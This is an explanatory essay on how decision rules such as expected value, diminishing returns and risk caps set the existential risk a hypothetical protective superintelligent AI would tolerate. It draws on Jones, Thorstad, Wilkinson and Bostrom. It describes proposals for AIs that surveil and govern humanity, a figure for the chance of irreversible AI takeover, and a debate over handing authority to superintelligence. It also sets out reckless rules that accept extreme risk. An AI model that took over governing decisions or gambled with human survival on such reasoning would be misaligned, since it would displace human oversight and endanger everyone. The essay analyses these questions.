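# Risk aversion and expected value in deciding how much existential risk to tolerate

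## The decision: how much existential risk to permit

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Permanent stagnation, in which people go on living but never achieve much more than they already have, also counts. Existential risk is the probability of such an event, and lowering it usually means giving up something else that people value.

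Suppose people built a protective AI, a superintelligent system far more capable than any human, with the task and the power to guard humanity against existential catastrophe. It could reduce the risk by banning the most dangerous experiments. It could then ban the research that leads up to them, then the trade in equipment for that research, then private conversation about any of it, and each ban might reduce the risk a little further. It has to stop somewhere, and wherever it does, it accepts some remaining risk in exchange for freedom, growth and the other things people want from the future.

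An AI charged with preventing existential catastrophes cannot forbid everything, because permanently freezing technology and society would itself be such a catastrophe. How complete a freeze must be to count depends on the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether the definition should be based on a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is roughly the value of the future averaged over everything that might happen. Under a worldwide ban on new technology that later generations could lift but almost certainly never would, humanity's potential would survive, at least on paper, but much of the expected value would be lost. An AI using the loss-of-potential definition could therefore impose the ban without counting it as a catastrophe.

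A world that stops developing is not reliably safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that economists have mostly studied the trade-off between growth and survival in models where stagnation carries no risk. Once some dangerous technology exists, further development can lower the risk, both by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster development increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk, so a protective AI could allow it without hesitation. The AI's decisions become hard above that rate, where each additional freedom adds to the probability of catastrophe.

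### Proposals for a protective AI

No protective AI exists, though several people have described one. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) sketched a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a very large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its other goals. It would be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. The time limit fits one premise of the proposal, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also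 considers a version that would permanently hold back the Singularity (the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI). Goertzel's list of goals includes no figure for how much risk the system should tolerate while in charge.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises several similar ideas from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides well enough that many doubt it exists. A "benevolent dictator" runs society openly under strict rules. A "gatekeeper" interferes as little as it can while preventing the creation of another superintelligence, but technological progress is still "forever stymied". Even very light interference can therefore lead to something close to permanent stagnation if it restricts the wrong thing.

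The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton adds that only such caring AIs will protect people from rogue ones. But an AI that cared for people as a mother does would still have to decide how much existential risk to permit.

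In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether a superintelligent AI should ever make decisions of this kind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta objected to any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep agency over the future. Amodei rejected the account the same day, but Axios stood by its story. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him and distinguished AI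 governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

Setting the level of existential risk for everyone is a matter of governing, so on Amodei's stated view it belongs to democratic processes. But whether a parliament or a machine decides, it still needs a way to compare a gain with a chance of catastrophe, and the candidate rules are the same for both.

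### Risk thresholds, one-off and standing

A risk threshold is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a decision rule permits for a given gain. Regulators already set similar limits. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites that figure alongside its own tentative limit of less than 1% existential risk per month for each company developing the most advanced AI. The group concedes that its limit is in one sense enormously high.

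The AI Futures Project reached 1% by supposing, for the sake of example, that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the 40% works out at roughly 1% per company per month. The 1% figure therefore reflects what looked achievable under competition rather than a judgment about how much danger the benefits of AI are worth.

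In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model around a monthly limit of this kind and calculates both the remaining probability of catastrophe and the services that customers lose. Gan reports both results but declines to convert one into the other. A risk threshold in the sense used here requires that conversion, and most of the disagreement is about how to make it.

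A percentage risk also means little until one knows how often humanity will face it. A one-off risk is faced once, as with an experiment that nobody will repeat. A standing risk recurs every period, so a monthly limit that sounds strict can allow a high risk over a decade. Gan gives the arithmetic for a constant hazard. A rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. At the same rate, the probability over ten years is about 70%.

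Writers on existential risk also distinguish state risks from step risks, a distinction that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk, such as the danger of an asteroid strike, comes from remaining in some condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. State risks are standing risks. A step taken once is a one-off risk, but an AI that allowed a new dangerous step every year would have created a standing risk. The distinction also shows why delay may not provide protection. In Gan's model, slowing AI development adds months of exposure to the systems already in use and doesn't change the danger of each advance, unless researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer.

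### A running example

Suppose the protective AI must decide whether to permit an activity, such as a new line of research. If it forbids the activity, the future is worth 100. If it permits the activity, there is a probability x of an existential catastrophe, which would make the future worth 0. Without a catastrophe, the future is worth 110, or 200 in a version with a larger gain. The risk threshold is the largest x at which the AI should still permit the activity.

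The example simplifies a good deal by treating x as a one-off risk and saying no as perfectly safe. The 100 stands for a decent future that is still developing, since permanent stagnation would belong much nearer the bottom of the scale. Not every catastrophe is worth exactly 0, because a stagnant world might be worth something and some futures might be worse than no future at all. For this reason, Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes survival as a gamble that could go well or terribly wrong.

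A market trader faces a gamble with the same structure on a cloudy morning. An indoor pitch will bring in $100 for certain, while an outdoor pitch will bring in $200 if the day stays dry and nothing if it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that decision theory deals with preferences among outcomes, such as going home with $200, and preferences among gambles, such as the outdoor pitch. The usual way to value a gamble is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

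If the chance of rain is 30%, the expected value of the outdoor pitch is 0.7 × $200 plus 0.3 × $0, which is $140. That is more than $100, so a trader who maximises expected value goes outside, and would do so at any chance of rain below 50%.

Suppose that the first $100 pays for rent and food, and anything beyond it buys small comforts. Each dollar after the first hundred matters a quarter as much to the trader as each dollar before it. Decision theorists represent how strongly someone prefers each outcome with numbers called utilities. The trader's utilities are 0 for nothing, 100 for $100 and 125 for $200. The outdoor pitch has an expected utility of 0.7 × 125, or 87.5, which is less than the 100 from staying indoors, so the trader stays indoors. The decision has reversed even though the probabilities and takings are the same, and the trader will now go out only if the chance of rain is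 below 20%.

Mogensen warns against inferring "maximise expected value" from "maximise expected utility", the orthodox theory of rational choice. Someone is risk neutral about a good if they are indifferent to spreading its possible amounts further apart while the average stays the same. The orthodox theory does not require risk neutrality, because utility need not increase in proportion to money, lives or even moral value.

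### Three meanings of risk aversion

The cautious trader just described is risk-averse in the sense most common in economics, because each extra unit of good is worth less than the last. This caution comes entirely from how outcomes are valued, and it can greatly affect how much existential risk a planner accepts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models growth driven by advanced AI, using a parameter called risk aversion to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the parameter is above one, the model's planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. When it is one or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and the amount depends much more on the speed of growth.

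A different trader might value every dollar equally and still stay indoors, because she gives the prospect of earning nothing more weight than its 30% probability. Orthodox theory does not allow for this attitude, but the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended it as rational, and Mogensen sets out how her theory works. A risk function, r, converts the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a decision weight. With r(p) = p², the 70% chance of a dry day gets a weight of 0.49, so the outdoor pitch scores 0.49 × 200, or 98, slightly less than the certain 100 from staying indoors. Buchak calls people with a convex risk function like this one risk-avoidant. They can agree with a risk-neutral person about what each outcome is worth and differ only in how they weigh the probabilities.

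The remaining meaning of risk aversion treats the probability of disaster as a separate consideration. The finance note *Comment* (2009) contrasts the economist Harry Markowitz's aim of maximising an investor's expected utility with A. D. Roy's safety-first criterion, under which the investor picks the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster. A safety-first trader never takes the outdoor pitch while any rain is possible, whatever it pays. A milder version lets the trader go out whenever the chance of earning nothing is below a cap of, say, 1%. Bostrom's maxipok, the rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, is a rule of the same kind.

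In the running example, these attitudes lead to very different thresholds for the same activity. The table uses the trader's numbers, so in the second row each unit of value above 100 counts a quarter as much as each unit below 100.

| Rule | Highest x permitted for a gain to 110 | Highest x permitted for a gain to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 9.1% | 50% |
| Extra good counts for less | 2.4% | 20% |
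| Worse outcomes get extra weight, r(p) = p² | 4.7% | 29% |
| Cap the probability of catastrophe at 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Minimise the probability of catastrophe | 0% | 0% |

The figures depend on the numbers chosen, and a steeper loss of value or a more strongly bowed risk function would lower the second and third rows. The contrast in how the rows respond to the gain depends less on them. The first three rules permit more risk when the gain is larger, whereas a cap or a minimising rule does not, so raising the 200 to two million would leave the last two rows unchanged.

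The instruction "be risk-averse" would therefore be badly incomplete for a protective AI. An AI following it could permit a 29% chance of catastrophe for the larger gain, or no chance at all, and the people it protects do not share a single attitude to risk that would determine which level to permit.

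## What maximising expected value permits

An AI that maximises expected value can find its risk threshold in the running example with a single comparison. Let V be the value of the future if the AI forbids the activity, and V′ the value if it permits the activity and no catastrophe follows. Forbidding gives V for certain. Permitting gives V′ with probability 1 − x and nothing with probability x, so its expected value is (1 − x)V′. That exceeds V whenever

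x < 1 − V/V′

This gives the running example's limits of 9.1% (1 − 100/110) and 50% (1 − 100/200). Only the ratio of the two values matters, so the limits are the same whether the 100 stands for a thousand years of decent life or a trillion. However much there is to lose, the AI would accept a one in eleven chance of losing it all for a future that is 10% better.

Forbidding the activity is rarely as safe as the example assumes. If the strict option carries its own risk s, it is worth only (1 − s)V, and the limit on the total risk under the permissive option rises to 1 − (1 − s)V/V′. With s at 5%, the AI would permit a total risk of 13.6% for the smaller gain and 52.5% for the larger. Humanity would face 5 percentage points of that risk even if the activity were forbidden, so for the smaller gain the activity itself may add up to 8.6 points, slightly less than before.

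If a catastrophe has a value C other than zero, the limit becomes (V′ − V)/(V′ − C). For the smaller gain, the AI may accept a risk of up to 11.1% if the catastrophe is a permanent stagnation worth 20, but only 4.8% if it is a future of misery worth −100.

### When the risk recurs

For standing risks, the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model that goes back to Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same probability h of extinction. The probability that humanity survives i centuries is (1 − h)^i, so the expected value of the whole future is v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + …, which sums to v(1 − h)/h. When h is small, this is roughly v/h. At a hazard of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

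If an activity permanently doubles the value of every century, the AI can let a standing risk rise until the expected number of centuries has halved, which is the break-even point. This happens before the hazard itself doubles. A hazard of 0.1% per century can rise to just under 0.2%, and one of 20% can rise to 33%. If the activity permanently raises the value of every century by 10%, a hazard of 0.1% can rise only to about 0.11%.

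That is far below the 9.1% allowed by the one-off rule, although the AI gives up about one eleventh of the expected future in both cases. An AI that confused the two and allowed 9.1% extra risk in every century would cut the expected future from about a thousand centuries to about ten.

Temporary gains are different, because the risk they can justify depends on how dangerous the world already is. In Thorstad's model, adding one percentage point to this century's risk alone lowers expected value by 0.01 × v/h. At a hazard h of 20%, that is a twentieth of one century's value v, which a modest temporary benefit could outweigh. At 0.1% the loss is ten centuries' worth, and hardly any temporary benefit could justify it. An AI that expects the world to stay dangerous should therefore be fairly willing to trade safety for short-run gains, since there isn't much expected future to protect.

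Background danger also lowers the value of removing any single threat. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworks a cost estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. One of their models put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per life-year saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% chance of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. With a 1% chance, it barely changes. A protective AI that bans only one dangerous activity may likewise achieve much less than it appears to.

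The simple model leaves out growth and the possibility that danger is temporary. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, the expected total becomes v(1 − h)/h², and doubling v justifies raising a small hazard by only about 41%. Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the hazard is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century.

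Thorstad doubts the usual arguments for a time of perils, but sets aside the possibility that AI could end it by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. A working protective AI would be such an entity. If it is confident it can keep later risks low, it should be very reluctant to accept extra risk now for temporary benefits. The 9.1% limit for a permanent 10% improvement would still apply, because the value of that improvement also grows with the length of the future.

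Even a small credence in a long, safe future can dominate the calculation. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. In the simple model, a 1% credence in a hazard of 0.01% contributes about 100 centuries of expected value, while a 99% credence in a hazard of 20% contributes about four. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* objects that Yetter-Chappell offers no substantial new evidence for giving the hypothesis even that much probability. The objection is fair, but it is awkward for expected-value maximisers, whose threshold for temporary gains may depend mostly on whether a speculative probability is 1% or a hundredth of that.

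### Gains that add and gains that multiply

A protective AI would face many requests, and the sequence matters. Suppose the world starts at a value of 1 and each permitted activity adds 0.1. After n successes the world is worth 1 + 0.1n, and the next step is worth a risk of at most

0.1 / (1 + 0.1(n + 1))

The limit is 9.1% for the first step, 4.8% after ten steps and 0.9% after a hundred. It falls because each step offers the same gain, but there is more to lose. So an AI that maximises expected value accepts less risk as the world improves, even without any aversion to risk. But if it took every step at exactly the break-even risk, the chance of surviving the first hundred would be only one in eleven, because at break-even the survival probability falls by the same factor as the value rises.

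When gains multiply, the AI never becomes stricter about risk. An activity that doubles the value of the future justifies a risk of up to 50% every time, however often it is repeated.

### Double or nothing with the world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried said that a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths would not interact, because copying the Earth would not double the value if people would eventually have settled the second one anyway, which he thought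 possible. With that granted, he did not refuse. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The expected-value rule supports his choice to play, because a 49% risk is just below the 50% limit for a doubling. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After n rounds, the expected value is 1.02^n times its starting value, and the probability that anything is left is 0.51^n.

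| Rounds | Chance that the world survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 10^30 | 7.2 |

Playing one more round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so the AI would always have good reason to accept the next round, and there would be no best time to stop. But never stopping leads to catastrophe with probability 1, and so is worth nothing.

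Two years later Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as "willing to flip a coin" over life on earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) sets this remark beside the interview. Bankman-Fried's conviction doesn't refute the arithmetic, since stealing customers' money is a separate matter from accepting a thought experiment.

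A better reply is that nobody can double the value of the world indefinitely. Thorstad makes a related point about models in which the value of each century grows exponentially. In these models, the expected value of the future is infinite if growth outpaces the hazard, as it does in the Cowen game, where 2 × 0.51 is greater than 1. But Thorstad calculates that income per person growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000 would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries, and wellbeing need not grow as fast as the economy. After a while, real opportunities probably look more like the additive steps, though a protective AI might still face several doublings early on. Three rounds of the game leave only a 13% chance of survival.

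### The case for expected utility

The strongest formal support for weighing outcomes by their probabilities is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to an agent who can rank any two gambles and whose rankings are transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The agent's preference for one gamble over another must also survive adding a small enough chance of any other outcome, however good or bad, to either gamble. Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must never reverse the agent's ranking of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent chooses as if assigning each outcome a utility and maximising expected utility.

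The argument depends most on the last condition, independence. It is closely related to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in circumstances where both give the same result. Suppose a protective AI is choosing between two laboratory rules, and an asteroid that neither rule could stop may strike. If it strikes, the outcome is the same under either rule, so the AI should choose the rule it prefers for the case in which the asteroid misses. Many people violate this principle in a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, even though it sounds almost undeniable.

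However, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports maximising expected utility, which need not mean maximising expected value. Mogensen explains that the theorem's utilities come from the agent's choices among gambles. The axioms therefore cannot show that a cautious agent has made a mistake.

A common argument for maximising expected value appeals to the long run. If someone faces the same gamble many times, independently, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) discusses Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once and don't get enough repetitions for this to help. Wilkinson answers that moral outcomes depend on the choices of countless agents, whose gains and losses can average out. That works for a charity choosing between medical programmes, but not for existential risk, because no later gambles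 can offset the first loss.

Another argument is that money matters less as one gets more of it, but a unit of moral value is by definition always worth one unit. On a view that adds up the wellbeing in every life, the billionth happy life contributes as much as the first. Wilkinson therefore finds it odd to rank two gambles one way when a thousand lives are at stake and the opposite way when every outcome is a million times larger. This is a real reason to resist diminishing returns in moral value, but it also leads to accepting some very strange gambles.

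### St Petersburg and fanaticism

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, and so on), so the total is infinite. An expected-value maximiser would give up any guaranteed finite amount of value to play, even though the prize is 4 or less three times out of four.

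Every possible prize is finite, so the player values the gamble more highly than any prize it could deliver. Mogensen points out that the standard axioms, when extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, rule out preferences like this and require utility to have an upper limit. If moral value has no upper limit, utility cannot be proportional to it, so the extended axioms are incompatible with maximising expected value, which the standard axioms seemed to support.

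Nobody could fund this game, but Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that humanity's prospects may have an even worse structure. In a related gamble, the Pasadena game, the possible gains and losses contribute 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on to the expected value. Adding the same terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the evidence about the far future supports a probability distribution with the same defect, partly on the basis of a model in which civilisation spreads into isolated clusters that reproduce. If so, an AI using the plain expected-value rule could not compare any two options. Wilkinson proposes an extension of the rule to solve this problem, and notes that some forms of risk aversion would also solve it.

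Even without infinite games, maximising expected value leads to what philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson defines this as the view that for any modest good and any probability, however tiny, there is some good large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than having the modest good for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, includes the corresponding claim about disasters, that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse than a certain, lesser harm. A fanatical protective AI might allow near-certain extinction for a minute chance of an astronomically good future, or ban ordinary research because of a minute chance of astronomical suffering.

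Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also argues from uncertainty about the past. Suppose an agent rejects fanaticism and prefers a safe option to a risky one with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The agent is also uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding the unknown past value to both options gives the risky one at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. The agent must then prefer the risky option. Yet it knows that if it excavated the valley and learned the true figure, it would prefer the safe one again,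 whatever the figure was.

That position is uncomfortable, but the argument gives only limited support to the expected-value rule. Wilkinson's examples of sufficiently wide uncertainty include Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with very heavy tails, and these have no expected value either.

### The price of a ceiling on value

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

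There are three ways to respond. Someone who accepts every trade is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's term for what Wilkinson calls fanatical. Someone who refuses one of the trades, however much larger the next prize, is timid. The third response is to reject transitivity and say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, would rather set the theory aside when it produces results like these, since people managed without it for most of history. This is reasonable advice for a person with other ways of deciding. A protective AI would still need some way to decide how to answer a request, so its designers would have to specify what it should use instead of the theory.

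The natural way for an expected-value maximiser to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. If no future can be worth more than 1,000 and the world is now worth V, the largest risk that any gain could justify is 1 − V/1,000. In Cowen's game, a world worth 100 can double three times, to 800, but cannot double again. At a value of 999, the AI would refuse a 0.2% risk for any possible gain. The economist Charles Jones has studied how a similar ceiling on the utility of consumption affects how much AI risk is tolerable.

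The refusal becomes harder to defend when Beckstead and Thomas break it into steps. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of activating, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer modifies it so that it usually saves 10,000, but saves only 999 in one activation out of a hundred. That looks like an obvious improvement. The engineer then repeats the modification, so that each time the machine saves ten times as many lives in the usual case and one fewer in the rare case. After a thousand changes, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that rates this machine no better than the original must either hold that at least one change was not an improvement or give up transitivity.

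A ceiling also makes decisions on Earth depend on events far away. If the total value of the universe determines how close the AI is to the ceiling, a great deal of happiness in another galaxy makes any improvement here nearly worthless. Misery elsewhere can have the opposite effect. Mogensen describes an S-shaped utility curve, bounded at both ends, which makes an agent risk-averse when the world as a whole is good and risk-seeking when it is bad. An AI with that curve might gamble with human survival because it believed distant populations were suffering.

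Setting the ceiling very high would avoid most of this. As Mogensen notes, a curve that bends slowly enough is almost straight over the range of outcomes that a decision can affect, possibly including human extinction. But the thresholds would then be roughly the same as those for a straight line.

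## How diminishing returns change the tolerable risk

A ceiling on total value is hard to defend, but a limit on what one person can get out of one year's spending is more plausible, since even a billionaire has only so much time to enjoy it. Models of how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify give estimates from under 1% to over 90%. The size of the benefits explains surprisingly little of that range. How quickly extra consumption loses its value and whether AI would also lengthen people's lives matter more.

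### Curvature and the price of a year of life

Economists usually describe diminishing returns with a single number, the curvature, written γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar to that person falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. Adding up the value of all the dollars gives the utility of consuming an amount c in a year:

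u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ is exactly 1

If γ is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so utility never exceeds ū.

The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, with death at 0. We can't infer it from choices between amounts of money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, therefore starts from estimates of how people trade money against small risks of dying. These put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

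If today's consumption is the unit, utility today is then 6, and the ceiling is 7 if γ is 2 and 6.5 if γ is 3. The average American already has more than 85% of the utility that any amount of consumption could provide. In the running example, unlimited wealth would raise the value of the future from 100 to only 117 if γ is 2 or 108 if γ is 3, so no increase in consumption could raise it to 200.

The table below gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that a permanent rise in consumption would justify, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level.

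| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 times | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The choice of γ makes a fairly modest difference for a doubling but matters a great deal for a thousandfold rise. This is because each further doubling adds as much utility as the last at γ = 1, while almost all the utility gain comes from the first tenfold increase at γ = 3.

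### Growth against extinction

In Jones's simpler model, an AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, and each year of running carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones admits to having made up the risk figures. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life < growth per year

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. At today's multiple of six, growth of 10% justifies a risk of up to 1.7% a year. The size of the population and the discount rate both cancel out, since every person in every future year stands to gain from the growth and to lose from the extinction.

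If the risk is 2% a year, nobody should switch the AI on. If it is 1%, the AI should run for a while and then stop, because as people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption and the tolerable risk falls. It reaches 1% once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long that takes depends on γ. At γ = 1, the AI stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, and the total extinction risk is about one in three. At γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. At γ = 3, it stops after less than two and a half years, and the total risk is 2%.

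Jones also considers a one-off risk, which everyone faces at the moment the AI comes into use. A planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone who will ever live. The AI is worth using if the risk is below

1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

which is the break-even formula for expected value with utilities in place of values. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births.

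With γ = 2, for example, the future would be worth 350 for each person now alive if everyone enjoyed the maximum utility of 7 from the start. Without AI, growth of 2% leaves people below that maximum for a long time, which reduces the value by 25, to 325. Growth of 10% cuts the shortfall to about 8 and raises the value to 341.7, so the tolerable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would raise the value only to 350, which would justify a risk of 7.1%.

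| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which is another case of fanaticism. Jones finds the result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* also puts the dividing line between cautious and bold planners at 1, but the tolerable risk falls gradually as γ rises above that line. At γ = 1.5, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 10% for faster growth, so someone who is unsure whether γ is 1.5 or 3 has two estimates of the tolerable risk that differ by a factor of five.

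### Why longer life is different

Halving the death rate raises the maximum tolerable risk at γ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%, and almost none of that increase depends on growth. At γ = 2, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%.

The ceiling in Jones's utility function applies to what one person can enjoy in one year, so each additional year of life adds another 6 or 7 units of utility. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. If a person faces a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a yearly chance δ of dying with everyone else, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters.

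Jones acknowledges that this equivalence is also the model's weakest point. The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones notes that accounting for this could lower the limit on tolerable risk. The value placed on a year of life has a related problem, because it is based on the small risks people accept to themselves, and they may not accept large risks to everyone at the same rate.

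Caring more about the distant future moves the limit in opposite directions for the two kinds of gain. If AI offers only wealth, the limit falls towards zero as the discount rate does, even when the wealth is infinite. An economy growing at 2% a year would get close to the ceiling within a couple of centuries without AI, so AI would only bring that gain forward, while putting an almost endless future at risk.

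If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90%. In Jones's example, the planner's discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A steady benefit is worth about 180 times its yearly value at the first rate and 2,000 times at the second. AI therefore makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so the planner would accept a 91% existential risk to get it.

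Part of the elevenfold gain from halving the death rate comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version, the same number of people are born each year and live 200 years instead of 100. Without discounting, that justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Both versions also assume that, without AI, people would never live longer than they do now. Suppose ordinary medicine would achieve the same 200-year lives a century later. In the simpler version, AI would then only bring longer lives forward by a hundred years, and the limit for a planner who doesn't discount would fall towards zero, just as it does for wealth. A planner with a very long view therefore needs to know whether AI would make a permanent difference or only bring a benefit sooner, which is hard to say for medical progress.

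### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom long argued for giving priority to existential risk because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves those people out and asks what would be best for people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

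(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

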